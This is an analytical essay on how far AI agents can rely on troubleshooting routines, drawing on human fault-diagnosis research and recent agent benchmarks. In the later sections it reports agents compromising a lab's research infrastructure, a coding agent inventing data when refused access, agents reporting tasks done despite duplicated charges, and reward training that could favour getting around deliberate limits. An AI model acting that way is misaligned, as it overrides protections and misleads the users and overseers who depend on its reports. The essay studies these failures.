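People seem to have learned a lasting skill from the aid only if they had the time and background to do so. According to Rouse, people under time pressure adopted fairly brute-force strategies. Knerr and colleagues suggest that the first-semester trainees may have used the crossed-out components to simplify the task without trying to understand why the computer had crossed them out.

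### From networks to engines

The experiment with simulated equipment comes closest to testing whether a general skill helps with a real system. Rouse's group built a simulator called FAULT that gave trainees a diagram of a system, such as a turboprop engine, and a symptom, such as the engine failing to light. Trainees had to repair the system as cheaply as possible. Reading a gauge was free, but removing a part for a bench test or replacing one cost money.

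Trainees who had practised on the networks with the computer aid made cheaper repairs to the three simulated systems than those who had practised without it. They used fewer expensive procedures, such as bench tests, and read the free gauges more often, a habit they had apparently picked up from the networks even though those had no gauges. An agent does much the same when it reads a log before reinstalling anything.

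Since the groups differed only in how they had practised on the networks, something they learned there must have carried over. But both groups had practised on networks, so the experiment can't show that such practice is better than none. Practice without the aid might have taught wasteful habits that the other group avoided. No group spent the same hours practising on the simulated engine instead, which might have worked better still. The trainees were in their fourth semester of aircraft maintenance and had a diagram in front of them, so they had plenty of knowledge to use alongside the general skill.

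Ruston Hunt, one of Rouse's doctoral students, developed a model of human fault-finding with two kinds of rules. Symptom rules go straight from a pattern of symptoms to a likely cause and require experience with similar equipment, while structural rules follow the connections between components and require only a diagram. *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (1982), a set of Georgia Tech progress reports by Rouse, reports that the model matched half of people's actions exactly and used the same rules as they did about 70% of the time. People evidently switch between recognizing a fault and searching for it, so it may be a mistake to ask which one they rely on.

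In a 1985 review of the experimental research, Nancy Morris and Rouse concluded that teaching people the theory of how a system works doesn't by itself make them good at repairing it. They recommended training that makes people explicitly use their knowledge of the system when deciding what to do. This suggests that troubleshooters need both knowledge of the system and a strategy for applying it.

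### Adding a map of the system

*Training of systematic diagnosis*, a Dutch paper on naval technicians, reports that novices couldn't retrieve relevant knowledge when they needed it, for instance when thinking of possible causes, and lost track of where they were in the diagnosis. The researchers built a computer system to guide them, but its help with strategy wasn't effective, possibly because the technicians lacked basic troubleshooting skills.

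A later method, structured troubleshooting, combined a general strategy with a functional decomposition of the equipment, which describes what its parts do at several levels of detail. A radar, for example, might consist of a transmitter, a receiver and a display, and the technician looks inside the receiver only after establishing that the fault is there. *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* (Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, 2000) reports that technicians trained this way solved twice as many malfunctions as conventionally trained ones, in less time and after shorter training. *Structured Troubleshooting*, a conference paper on the same method, reports that schools could cut conventional training by 33% without loss in troubleshooting performance.

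This effect is much larger than any in the Mastermind experiment, but the method taught both the decomposition and the strategy, so some of the improvement might have come from the decomposition alone. A group that learned only the decomposition would have shown how much. The earlier guidance system's failure makes it likely that the decomposition mattered a great deal, though that system used a different form of training.

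The strategy is the same for every system, but each system needs its own decomposition. In a navy, engineers can work this out once per system and teach it to everyone. A technician facing an undocumented system has to form a new abstraction by working out which parts belong together and what each group does. Structured troubleshooting is therefore evidence that general strategies are useful, but not that they make new abstractions unnecessary.

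### Whether thinking skills belong to a context

In *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989), the psychologists David Perkins and Gavriel Salomon asked whether thinking skills are general or tied to particular subjects. Many educators had hoped to teach general problem-solving, but research suggested that experts rely on large stores of specialized knowledge, and people often failed to apply a lesson in a new setting. Perkins and Salomon concluded that general skills exist but always work on particular knowledge. They compared these skills to the human hand, which can grip many kinds of objects but needs an object to grip and adjusts its grip to each one.

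They also distinguished two ways a skill can transfer. On the "low road", a person practises in many varied situations until the skill becomes nearly automatic and similar-looking situations trigger it. On the "high road", a person deliberately extracts a principle from one situation and looks for places to apply it. Reinforcement learning across many environments resembles the low road, so it should work best where the new environment looks familiar. The generalized notes that helped Sonnet 4.6 with the catapult puzzles are closer to the high road.

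Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki (1986) drew a related distinction between routine and adaptive experts. A routine expert carries out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedures work and can change them, or invent new ones, when conditions change. The two can look identical as long as nothing unusual happens. This distinction differs from the one between crystallized and fluid intelligence because an adaptive expert's flexibility comes from understanding a particular field and may not extend beyond it.

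Hatano and Inagaki thought that varied work encourages adaptive expertise and that pressure to earn rewards discourages it, because people then stick to what already works. Outcome-based reinforcement learning puts a model under something like that pressure, and the model's written reasoning shrank during Wang and colleagues' Sokoban training. The analogy is loose, though, because a developer can change what the training rewards, as Jiang and colleagues did by giving early attempts credit for later successes.

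### From trainees to language models

Language models need information about the system just as people do, because any solver needs it to solve the problem. An agent that doesn't know the order of a chain can't halve it either. But a model usually starts with far more of this information than a trainee. A first-semester mechanic may not know what a low turbine temperature suggests, while a model has probably read about it many times. A model can therefore achieve much more with the same weak method, because it can fill in likely causes, normal readings and a rough decomposition from memory.

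For this reason, the fact that strategic guidance didn't help naval novices is weak evidence about how agents will do on common software. It may be better evidence about rare systems. For example, Sharma and colleagues' written advice on Brainfuck didn't help Sonnet 4.6 until they added working code. Like the novices, Sonnet may have understood the strategy but lacked the basic skills to carry it out.

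The soldiers had three hours of training, whereas a model may go through many thousands of rollouts, so weak transfer after a short course doesn't set an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can do. The experiments also rely on skills that people already have. A mechanic who moves from a network on a screen to a diagram of an engine already knows how to read diagrams and follow instructions, while small language models often seem to lose much of their skill when the interface changes.

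Researchers could also use Rouse's design to find out how much an agent's success depends on stored knowledge. They could build three versions of a simulated engine and plant the same faults in each. The first would have the usual part names and connections, the second would replace the names with numbers, and the third would keep the names but connect the parts in an unusual way, shown in an accurate diagram. An agent with a sound general method should do reasonably well on all three, though more slowly without the names. An agent that relies mostly on what it remembers about engines would do well on the first, badly on the second, and perhaps worst on the third, where its memory would lead it to the wrong part.

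## Where troubleshooting routines stop working

An agent with good habits and plenty of background knowledge can still meet obstacles that it can't or shouldn't troubleshoot. It may have no sign that anything is wrong, or its attempts may do damage that it can't repair. These cases mostly count against the premise that routines clear most obstacles in real work. Some would be just as hard for an agent with excellent fluid adaptation.

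### When nothing reports a failure

Suppose the map program gets the height of each hill from an online service, and the service returns 310 metres for a hill that is 460 metres high. The number has the right format, so the program prints it on the map. The agent never starts troubleshooting because there is no error message.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much the error message matters. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as a file system and a travel booking service, and made one tool call go wrong per run. The call timed out, the tool disappeared, a parameter was renamed, or the tool returned a corrupted value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The study tested six models, a reasoning version and an ordinary version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A separate language model, which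 wasn't told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next remarks whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

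Agents noticed 91.3% of the announced faults overall and 58.8% of the silent ones. The second figure overstates their ability to detect silent faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If they raised false alarms about the corrupted values at the same rate, they detected only about 44% of them ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)).

The last column shows that corrupted values hardly changed how the runs ended. (Even two fault-free runs of the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.) But the corruption changed only what the agent read, and the measure covers only the state of the simulated system. An agent that read a wrong account balance and passed it on to the user could still count as having recovered.

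Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found much larger losses with their benchmark, ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks in which agents pass results from one tool to the next, so a bad value can ruin everything after it. Each fault is announced or silent, and affects either the first call to a tool or every call. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. Two of the nine models had these success rates:

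| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Announced, first call | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Announced, every call | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, first call | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, every call | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Even with the warning, the nine models' recovery rate averaged 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for announced ones. Zhu, Ma and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 4.9 points in recovery and 17.9 in task success. That trend is based on six models from four developers, so differences in training could easily account for it.

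The best reply is that agents can often catch silent errors when told to look. The warning raised Gemini's success on silent first-call faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, so checking results may be a routine that training hasn't yet made habitual. But when Kraishan told the two Claude Haiku models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, they noticed 59.6% of silent faults, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. The reasoning versions treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions, though Kraishan's method would miss any faults they noticed but didn't mention.

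Developers can also use software to flag silent failures. In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), software checks each tool result against known requirements and attaches a note if the result breaks one. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

But somebody has to know the requirement. A stock count of minus three is wrong in any shop, whereas 310 metres is a reasonable height for a hill. To doubt that height, the agent needs to know something about this particular hill, such as that the contour lines around it go up to 450. Comparing a result with other evidence is a general habit, but the right evidence depends on the subject. In an unfamiliar system, the agent may first have to work out how the parts are related, which takes fluid adaptation.

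### When an attempt can't be taken back

Retrying is a good routine only if a failed attempt does no harm. Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $40 and the request times out. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the customer and its reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases. If it retries without checking and the first charge went through, the customer pays twice.

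A careful agent would look at the list of charges before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested this with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The instructions told the agents to make every action happen exactly once. Six frontier models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action this often:

| What happened to the first request | Duplicates |
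|---|---|
| It worked, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It worked, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it almost completely solves the problem of a lost reply, although two weaker models still duplicated 18% of those actions. Checking can fail when the first request is still in progress, because the agent finds no charge on the list and tries again, and then both requests take effect. Astra did best of the six models in this situation, with duplicates in 25% of cases, but no agent can guarantee success by checking alone.

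The paper proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the first request never runs. In the other, it runs after a delay longer than the agent will wait. The agent sees the same timeout and the same empty list in both. It has to retry in the first situation to finish the task, so it will also retry in the second and create a duplicate. Fluid adaptation wouldn't help, because the agent has no evidence to distinguish the two situations.

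The best remedy is for the service to accept idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request, and the service carries out at most one request with each key. Retrying with the same key is therefore harmless, however long the first request takes. When the researchers let every relevant action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

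When a service offered no way to check whether an action had happened, the frontier models asked a human operator for help in 87% of cases with a fault, and duplicated 13% of actions. When they could check, they duplicated 28% to 31%, apparently because they trusted a check that was incomplete.

Users may not learn about a duplicate from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one. Training won't necessarily prevent duplicates, because a reward that depends only on whether the charge exists is the same for two charges as for one. Idempotency keys prevent only repetition, so they don't help if the first attempt was itself the mistake, such as an email to the wrong customer.

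### When the obstacle is there on purpose

Some obstacles are limits that the agent should respect. If the map archive denies access because the user has no licence, finding another way in would be a failure. But when the reward is based on the final result, a rollout that gets around the restriction earns the same reward as one that installs a missing package, unless the check also looks for the violation. Training could therefore make an agent more persistent in cases where it should stop.

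OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July, agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its controls.

An agent often can't tell from the wording of an error message whether something is broken or a rule is being enforced. "Permission denied" probably means a setting is wrong if the agent created the folder a minute ago, but it probably means access is restricted on purpose if the folder contains the company's payroll. The agent has to consider who set the restriction and why.

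One reply is that stopping to ask is also a routine, and it requires no new abstraction. But it interrupts people. Suppose an agent meets 100 refusals, of which 95 are harmless mistakes in the settings and five are deliberate, and a person needs two minutes to answer each question. Asking every time takes 200 minutes, or 40 minutes for each deliberate limit. That is worthwhile if ignoring a deliberate limit does more harm, on average, than losing 40 minutes of work, which seems likely for payroll records and unlikely for a folder of temporary files. The agent could interrupt people less often by asking only when the restriction protects something that belongs to somebody else.

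The habit of asking when access is refused isn't reliable yet, at least in smaller models. The coding agent that Woo and colleagues tested sometimes invented data when a service refused access. If a colleague has left a private database open by mistake, the agent also gets no permission error to prompt it to ask, so it has to work out for itself that it shouldn't look inside. Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent access only to what the task requires.

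### When the agent has to judge what is worth doing

Work can also go badly when the agent overcomes nearly every technical obstacle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it is meant for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, rented graphics processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

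The agents did very well at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical barrier except a bug in the agent software, which the researchers patched. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' success is good evidence that routines can clear most technical obstacles in a long project.

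The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

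The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose feedback served much like an error message. One reviewer was a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't reconsider the experiments, even though the problem was the research design.

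Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and these reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar results, but both models now have successors. There was no human comparison, and the original authors had worked on their papers for months. But both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and finished with hours remaining, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the failures.

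It is less clear that better fluid adaptation would have prevented these failures. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or became attached to an early conclusion. An agent could quickly work out how a new system operates and still be bad at recognizing an interesting result.

One answer is to let people supply the judgment. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Staff there say agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held sessions to help researchers with their experiments, and attendance fell so much in 2026 that one team ended its sessions.

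But OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure comes from an automated classifier and covers about six months. It doesn't show how many interventions were about judgment, since some may have fixed a technical problem or added a missing detail.

OpenAI expects to need less of this help. According to Fortune (2026), the company's goal for March 2028 is a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. To build such a system, OpenAI would need some way to train or test judgment. AI reviewers might provide a way, but both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were bad, so we can't tell from it whether the reviewers would have recognized a good paper.

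### When practice can't be repeated

Judgment is hard to train partly because a decision's results can take so long to appear. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that for reinforcement learning to work well, a task must be "grindable" as well as automatically checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts from the same starting point.

GRPO, for example, needs to compare several attempts at the same task, and nobody can run the same election campaign more than once. Other algorithms can learn from single attempts, but after months of work they would still have only one result with which to evaluate thousands of decisions. Patel's other examples are building a business and winning court cases.

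Patel's evidence is that agents have improved more slowly at using websites than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but a shop will block a thousand agents that try to use its checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of work. The comparison is only suggestive, because Patel also mentions that pretraining includes less visual material and that video quickly fills a model's context. He expects progress to speed up once AI systems can build accurate imitation websites themselves.

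The best reply is that an agent doesn't need to practise elections in training if it can learn during the campaign. Polls, donations and conversations with voters provide some feedback long before election day. Human candidates can't practise the same election either, but they learn a lot from other people's campaigns, which a language model can read about. If training in other environments makes an agent good at gathering information and revising its plans, that may be enough.

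This reply may well be right about what agents will be able to do, but drawing the right lesson from a few ambiguous events is fluid adaptation. If the agent succeeds by learning quickly within the session, its success doesn't support the claim that it rarely needs to adapt.

Patel also suggests that agents could build simulations of their work and practise in them, which he calls "dreaming". He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each real move. Patel acknowledges that an election is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. An agent whose world model is wrong, as Opus's was in ka59, would practise for the wrong situation.

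### How much "most" has to cover

An agent that clears 95% of obstacles clears most of them by any ordinary standard, yet in the earlier example it failed most tasks with 20 obstacles. On the same assumptions, that it must clear every obstacle and that the obstacles are independent, it completes this share of tasks of different lengths:

| Obstacles in the task | 95% chance for each | 99% chance for each |
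|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

To finish nine in ten of the tasks with 20 obstacles, the agent would need to clear about 99.5% of obstacles.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied similar reasoning to time. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a person would need. The model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), whose data Ord used, had found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since changed his mind, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as concluding that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on.

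Treating obstacles as independent is unrealistic, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent clears 99% of obstacles in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but with 20 obstacles per task, the agent completes 82% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones. Its overall completion rate is about 48%, compared with 36% if every task were equally hard.

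In this example, the failure rate also seems to fall during a task. It starts at 5% per obstacle and is about 3.4% by the eleventh, because about 70% of the tasks still running by then are easy ones, not because any individual task has become easier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes this point about Ord's newer conclusion, arguing that comparing different tasks can't show whether agents become more reliable as they work. Running the same task many times could help show this.

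Obstacles within a task also affect each other. An agent that has fixed one missing dependency may fix the next one faster, which would raise the completion rate. But if the agent misses a wrong value early on, every later step can become harder, which would lower the rate.

Finding ways around obstacles can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose the agent clears 95% of obstacles directly and finds another route past 60% of the rest. It then gets past 98% of obstacles (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6) and completes 67% of tasks with 20 obstacles, compared with 36% if it never finds another route. The benefit is smaller if the other route has obstacles of its own. In ToolMaze, agents coped best when a failed tool had a direct substitute, and did worse when there was no alternative or when the alternatives required complicated combinations of tools.

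An agent looks for another route only if it knows the first one has failed. Kraishan's agents appeared to notice 59% of silent faults. If one of the 20 obstacles is silent, and we generously assume that the agent fixes every silent fault it notices, its completion rate falls from 67% to 40%. A few difficult obstacles can therefore matter more than the agent's success rate on all the others.

Human help has the opposite effect. If each task has 20 independent obstacles and an agent has a 95% chance of clearing each one, it will get stuck on one per task on average. If the user deals with those obstacles, the agent can finish nearly every task with about one interruption. If it works unattended overnight and can't find other routes, it will finish about a third of its tasks.
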